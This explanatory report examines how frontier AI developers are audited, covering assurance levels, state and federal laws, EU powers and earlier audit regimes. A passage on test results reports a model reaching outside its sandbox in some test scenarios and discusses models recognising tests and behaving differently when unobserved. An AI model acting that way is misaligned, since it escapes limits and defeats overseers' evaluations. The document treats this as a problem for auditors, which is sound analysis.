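The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any failures and doubts. Alternatively, a company could have its procedures graded on a five-level maturity scale, usually with level 3 as the target. On one sample scale, a company at level 1 makes few or no forecasts of when its models will reach dangerous capabilities, while a company at level 3 makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions.

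If a promise is still too vague, the reviewer can report that there was not enough information to decide, and list the wording the company should clarify. Homewood and colleagues also want companies to replace optional promises with conditional ones, such as a rule that the company must consult outside experts whenever a test gives a particular result.

This method would have helped with OpenAI's clause, because someone writing a control for it would have had to specify which test shows that a model can work alone for long periods, and would have discovered before the release that no robust test existed. But the company or a firm it hires would write the controls, and either could choose easy ones. Even if all five controls in the example are in place, the safety case may be wrong, because people can attend every meeting and overlook the same mistake.

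### When the company rewrites its own standard

A company that controls the document it is audited against can remove commitments from it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old promise as a binary trigger, which version 3.0 of the document replaced with more flexible responses.

If Anthropic fell behind on a required protection and kept training, an auditor would report a breach under the original wording but might report full compliance under version 3.0, even though the model and its protections would be the same. A yes-or-no trigger is also much easier to audit than a flexible response, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the response was reasonable.

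Anthropic's policy changed so often in 2026 that an annual review covering February to July would have to apply at least five sets of rules. Companies need to update their frameworks as they learn more about the risks, and Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and keeps a public log of revisions. Some revisions make compliance easier to check, such as one published in March that lets employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy.

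An auditor can deal with this by judging each decision against the version in force when it was made, and listing every promise the company has weakened or dropped since the last audit. Readers would then know whether a better result came from better behaviour or easier rules.

A company may also have more than one framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. An auditor who reports that OpenAI "follows its framework" would need to say which one.

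### Limited and reasonable assurance

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking things other than past accounts, defines two levels of assurance, which is how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. Both depend on "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor gives a clean conclusion when the company's statement is materially wrong (wrong enough to matter to the people relying on it).

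For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and gives a positively worded opinion, such as "The company followed its approval process in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, so the conclusion is worded negatively: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company did not follow its approval process."

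ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from a British accountancy body, explains that an auditor defines a material error the same way for both kinds of assurance but may test smaller samples for limited assurance. Suppose 10 of a developer's 200 releases lacked approval. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 97% of the time. A sample of 20 would do so only 66% of the time, although a missing approval would be equally serious in either audit.

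Brundage and colleagues call their lowest assurance level "limited" too, but their scale also depends on how far the company could deceive the auditor. METR did not claim to offer accountants' assurance when it agreed that the sabotage risk from Anthropic's 2025 models was very low. An accountant who had done one staff interview and could not verify the company's computing figures would probably have chosen the negative wording or given no conclusion. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who cannot obtain even limited assurance must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw, unless a qualified conclusion would be enough for readers.

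The standard also requires "criteria", the benchmarks the auditor measures the subject against. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, but AI auditors have no comparable rules for what counts as a safe model. They can therefore give reasonable assurance about an approval procedure much more easily than about the risk of a catastrophe.

### Why catastrophic risk has no obvious pass mark

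A financial auditor can set materiality as a sum of money, often a percentage of profit, and look for errors above that size. The accounts mostly describe past events, whereas a claim about catastrophic risk is a prediction about an event that nobody has observed.

Risk assessors usually combine the probability of harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that this method fails if the harm could be human extinction, because the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then make the risk infinite, and no developer could pass.

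Someone could set a maximum probability instead, but testing could rarely show that a model was below it. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure, all representative of real use. Even that many trials would provide little evidence about a model that misbehaves only in situations the tester never thought of.

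*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The company would have to show that it has taken every precaution whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An auditor can investigate this by asking which precautions other developers take that this company doesn't, and why. But a risk can be as low as is practicable and still be far too high, in which case somebody has to decide not to build the model.

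Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. An auditor who accepted such a definition would let the least careful competitor influence the standard a company has to meet.

### Why test results can mislead an auditor

A standard that requires a particular test score is only as good as the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. For example, a multiple-choice virology exam may show what a model knows about viruses without showing whether it could help a beginner grow one in a laboratory. In a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, Andrew Bean of Oxford and colleagues found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many published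 differences between models could be due to chance.

Models can also tell tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

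Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, but the rate could be higher when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Suppose, hypothetically, that it recognised half of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those. Its rate in the other half would then be 6.2%, and if it recognised nine in ten, its rate in the rest would be 31%. An auditor should therefore ask the company for separate results from runs in which the model voiced suspicion and runs in which it did not. Even that comparison may understate the problem, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

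Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to observe a model when it does not think anyone is watching. One way is to examine a random sample of real conversations. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objects that this does not let people anticipate problems. An auditor could use tests to look for new dangers and real conversations to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests.

A good test can also go out of date, as the dispute over Google's updated Deep Think showed. If an update makes a system much more capable, an auditor should not assume that safety tests of the older version still apply. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically study things that change slowly, such as safety culture, start a new review after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for safeguards that can change daily.

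### The standards an auditor could use now

Krywko reported that no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit existed as of September 2026. An auditor has to assemble one from documents written for other purposes.

| Document | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each company's own thresholds and safeguards | Whether they are strict enough |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Common duties to assess, reduce and report severe risks | How much risk each company may accept |
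| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST | Voluntary advice on managing AI risks | Any pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work | Whether a particular model is safe |
| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | How evaluators should disclose their access and conflicts of interest | What results a company should achieve |

The European code comes closest to combining compliance and adequacy. Signatories are expected to assess, at least once a year, whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they are following them. But the companies make that assessment themselves and set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

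*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the NIST and ISO documents are meant mainly for organisations' internal management. Some firms nevertheless audit clients against ISO/IEC 42001. Such an audit can show that a company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but a company can do both and still build a dangerous model. Kim and colleagues' method examines both the process and the resulting system. They tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, which are far simpler to assess than a frontier model. They say the method doesn't try to show that good processes cause good results, though they think this is a reasonable assumption.

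An outside panel can compare companies' frameworks without waiting for an official standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses independent reviewers to grade companies on their frameworks and five other subjects, including governance and risk assessment. The grades reflect whether a framework is adequate, which a compliance review does not assess. But the institute campaigns on AI risks and chooses the indicators, so a company might reasonably dispute its grade.

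Governments could settle some of these disagreements, and California's advisers want the state to set baseline standards that refer to national and international ones. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American states and other countries still disagree about key definitions and scope. For example, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI use a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, while the three American state laws use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

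### The Carnegie study of California's choices

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company uses national and international standards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). False statements about compliance can lead to fines.

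*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on November 10, advises California on how to apply SB 53. The title refers to the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say. The study defends this approach on the grounds that governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later.

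The study identifies three early choices that will shape the system for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also says California needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more sceptical. It argues that the law gives officials no systematic way to verify compliance, so they will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie study agrees that California has to strengthen its assessment system, but describes the law as a critical first step.

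Several contributors now work for organisations with a direct interest in these choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Michael Chen has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has joined OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, and they do not show that anyone slanted the advice.

The level of detail in a company's framework matters most to an auditor. SB 53 holds companies to promises they write themselves, so a company that makes specific promises takes a greater legal risk than one that stays vague. California could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to name the tests, the results that trigger action, the person who decides and the deadline. Companies could still choose their own technical methods, and auditors would have specific commitments to check.

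## Whether audits must be required by law to have effect

Frontier developers have so far chosen whether to be audited. Some voluntary audits have changed what companies did. Anthropic corrected a mistake after METR asked about it, and OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss-120b. But both companies had asked for the advice, and a legal duty matters more for a company that would rather keep auditors out or ignore their findings.

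### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign.

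The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts to break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
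- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and makes sure that managers act on them

Banks and listed companies already use much the same structure. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and the Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

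The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The board committee's deadline is softer, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by that same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

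The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards that the auditors would check are due. The auditors' job is also unclear. Under the accord, they would assess whether a company's controls work, but the December statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing models continuously. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI and Anthropic might say they have already met the hiring deadline, because both have outside evaluators and an "auditor or evaluator" satisfies the accord.

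National Law Review lists further gaps in the accord, which does not specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or what the report should contain. It also does not set out what the board committee should do if the auditor finds something serious, and no federal agency supervises the process. A company could comply by hiring a friendly consultant for a week and keeping the report secret.

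Even a voluntary promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, can act against a company that deceives its customers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could do the same if a company falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit. But a vague promise is harder to prove false than a specific one.

The task force may propose something firmer. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that at its first meeting the task force planned a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

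### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Mondaq (2026)). The law is the first in the United States to require frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, and both safety advocates and AI companies supported it, according to Hunton (2026). California will register auditors but won't require developers to hire one.

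The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law would not cover a developer that trained a very capable model with less computing power.

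A company must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departure from the rules. This is a compliance audit, so a company could pass with a weak framework.

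The auditor must check compliance with the whole section, which also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control. A thorough auditor could therefore compare the company's public safety claims with its internal evidence, though a cautious one might avoid the question because the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The required audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in a different section.

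Illinois gives auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company can make them read the material on its premises and restrict notes and copying, though it can't deny them access altogether, as it could with METR. But the company chooses the auditor, and the law's short independence rules say only that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment may not depend on the result. Nothing stops an auditor from taking a job with the client afterwards, and the state does not license auditors or inspect their work.

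Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the version the law gives them is still redacted. They would have to trust the company's account of what is missing unless they could get the full text another way, such as through a lawsuit.

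Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might be fined no more than it saved. The law also does not require a company to follow the auditor's recommendations.

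However, a company that breaks its own framework also commits a violation, so an audit report that describes a broken promise gives the attorney general most of what a case needs. This makes the report much more useful than one under the accord. The rule also gives companies a reason to prefer an auditor who interprets "substantial compliance" leniently.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could require audits in every state, or stop Illinois from requiring them. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have done some of both. It covered models above the same 10²⁶ threshold (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would have licensed independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could have suspended development that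 posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But the federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills have appeared. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three as they stood on December 4. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

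| Proposal | Who examines the developer | What makes the findings matter |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet federal standards before internal or external use, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

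The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would give an audit the most immediate effect, because a developer couldn't sell its model until the evaluation was complete. The developer would have a strong reason to cooperate, but also to hurry the evaluator or find a lenient one. A regulator with a long queue might come under pressure to accept thin reports.

The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by using government staff, whom the developer neither chooses nor pays. Its regulator could also make companies keep their models' capability growth within set bounds, which would give auditors something definite to check. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, because the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

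The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The Illinois law would let a developer follow suitable federal rules instead, but only if those rules required audits at least as strict.

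### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission itself investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (Compliance Hub (2026)). The Act does not require these developers to hire a yearly auditor.

The Act lets the Commission demand documents and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and require the developer to give them access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk.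 It can also restrict sale of the model or have it withdrawn.

The fines rise with a company's turnover, unlike those in Illinois. A 3% fine is €15 million for a developer with a turnover of €500 million and €1.5 billion for one with a turnover of €50 billion. Illinois can seek at most $3 million for a single violation.

Unlike a yearly audit, an investigation also depends on the Commission deciding to open it, and until then a company may go unexamined for years. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, a little over a year before its chief executive drafted the White House accord. Meta must still comply with the Act,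 but it has to show in some other way that it does.

Nobody yet knows whether these powers or the Illinois audits will make frontier models safer, but some older audit requirements have been in force long enough to show how such laws can fail.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools.

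The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

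Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software. The city's rules also cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and the employer decides whether it does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law, which the researchers call "null compliance".

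The penalties gave employers little reason to publish when in doubt. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count separately. But a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case. In related interviews, auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Publication and liability usually strengthen an audit, but here they weakened it because disclosing a bad result cost employers more than hiding it.

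The city did not make up for this with inspections. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

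Unsurprisingly, few people complained, since applicants usually can't tell that software rejected them, let alone that nobody audited it. Users of a frontier model would usually be unable to tell that it hadn't been audited, too.

Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. It requires large frontier developers to register from January 2027 and will publish a list of them, so anyone can compare it with the published audits and see which companies are missing. A company might still stay off the list by claiming that its models fall below the computing threshold, and officials would need access to its training records to disprove the claim. Illinois also charges the companies the cost of administering the law, which should make it easier to pay for staff who can read an audit critically. But the law doesn't require anyone to check the auditors' work, and the comptroller's count suggests that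 officials can miss a lot in a quick review.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes a much stronger audit duty. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they handle illegal content, advertising, researchers' access to data and wider risks to society. The European Commission designates these services by name, so none can decide for itself that the law does not apply to it.

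The first group of 19 services published most of their reports in late November 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta's and Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X instead hired the consultancy FTI, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, which specialises in checking algorithms, to audit Wikipedia.

Auditors had to give one of three opinions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion made the overall opinion negative. Many of the first overall opinions were negative, often because of a few failures among dozens of duties. The audits therefore produced unwelcome findings even though the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors. Requiring a separate verdict on each duty probably helped, because an auditor could not hide one failure in a favourable general conclusion.

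The overall opinions alone told readers little, though, because a platform could get a negative opinion for one late report or for serious failures. The quality of the detailed conclusions also depended on their benchmarks. The Act tells platforms to reduce risks to matters such as public debate and mental health but does not say how much is enough, and auditors often had to use definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Auditors of AI developers have the same difficulty with catastrophic risk.

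The law does require the platform to respond within a month of receiving recommendations. The platform must say what it will do about them, or justify rejecting them and describe its alternative. It must later publish that response together with the audit and its own risk assessment. Researchers and journalists can then follow a finding from one year to the next and ask why the platform has not dealt with it.

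The Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The audit did not start the case, since the Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before X's first audit report came out.

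This suggests the audits have served more as a source of information than as a trigger for penalties. A regulator with its own investigators can act before an auditor reports. It can also use auditors afterwards, because a platform that has broken the Act must propose a plan to fix the problem, including an independent audit of whether it has been fixed. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the auditor would have a precise question to answer, and a regulator would be waiting for the result.

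### How Facebook's privacy assessments changed

American regulators have also ordered audits of individual companies. In 2012, Facebook, now Meta, settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required it to have an independent assessor report on its privacy controls every two years.

PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the two years to February 2017 and found the controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their consent. Although the order was legally binding and the assessor was a large accounting firm, the report omitted this serious failure and reassured the regulator.

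When the scandal broke in 2018, the FTC investigated, and Facebook agreed the next year to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules. The FTC can now approve and remove the assessor, which must gather its own evidence and may not rely mainly on what managers say. An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and faces penalties if he lies.

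In May 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The FTC cited these findings when it proposed further restrictions, including a ban on making money from data about users under 18. Meta challenged the proposal in court.

Comparing Facebook before and after the change is useful because the audit was compulsory both times, but it covers only one company, and Facebook's controls changed along with its assessor. The later audit gave the regulator information it could act on, probably because the assessor answered to the regulator as well as to the company and could not accept managers' assurances as proof. The White House accord has the same broad structure of internal controls, an outside examiner and a board committee, but it has no equivalent of the FTC's power to remove the examiner or of the personal certification.

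The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because the factories' audits were compulsory under both the old and new systems.

### Insurers and government buyers

A company can also face consequences for a bad audit when no law requires audits. Insurers and large customers can make an audit a condition of doing business.

Insurers can hold companies to their claims about computer security. Many ask applicants whether they use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it did. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had used it to protect only its firewall and not its servers, and sued in 2022. The company agreed to cancel the policy, which left it without cover for the attack.

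That case also shows the limit of insurance as a check, because Travelers accepted the customer's word and investigated only after the attack. An insurer of frontier AI would have to pay for an audit before selling the policy, and it would do so only if the possible loss was large compared with the cost of the audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, sells cover for AI agents together with audits against its own standard, but its customers are mostly businesses that build or use agents. A frontier developer can go without insurance unless a law or an important customer demands it. Liability therefore has to come first, because a company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could create demand for insurance even if no government evaluator ever examined the developer.

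Government buyers have more direct influence. The US Defense Department used to let contractors self-certify that they properly protected sensitive information. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently protect it. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, the department is starting to require outside certification for many contracts, in phases. A contractor without a required certificate can't win the contract, which may matter more to it than a fine.

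A false claim to a government buyer can also be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a contractor has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting its security when it won federal contracts. The company settled in 2022 for $9 million, without admitting liability, and Markus received about $2.6 million. Someone in his position at an AI developer could know that an audit report was wrong when no outsider did, and would have a financial reason to come forward.

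Governments could apply the same conditions to the AI models they buy. They could require an audit at a stated assurance level, a copy of the unredacted report and a right to cancel if the developer hid something from the auditor. The threat of losing government business would be most convincing while several developers offered models of similar quality. If one model were clearly better, officials might find a reason to buy it anyway. A purchasing rule also would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only internally. The Illinois law does cover internal use, and requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months.
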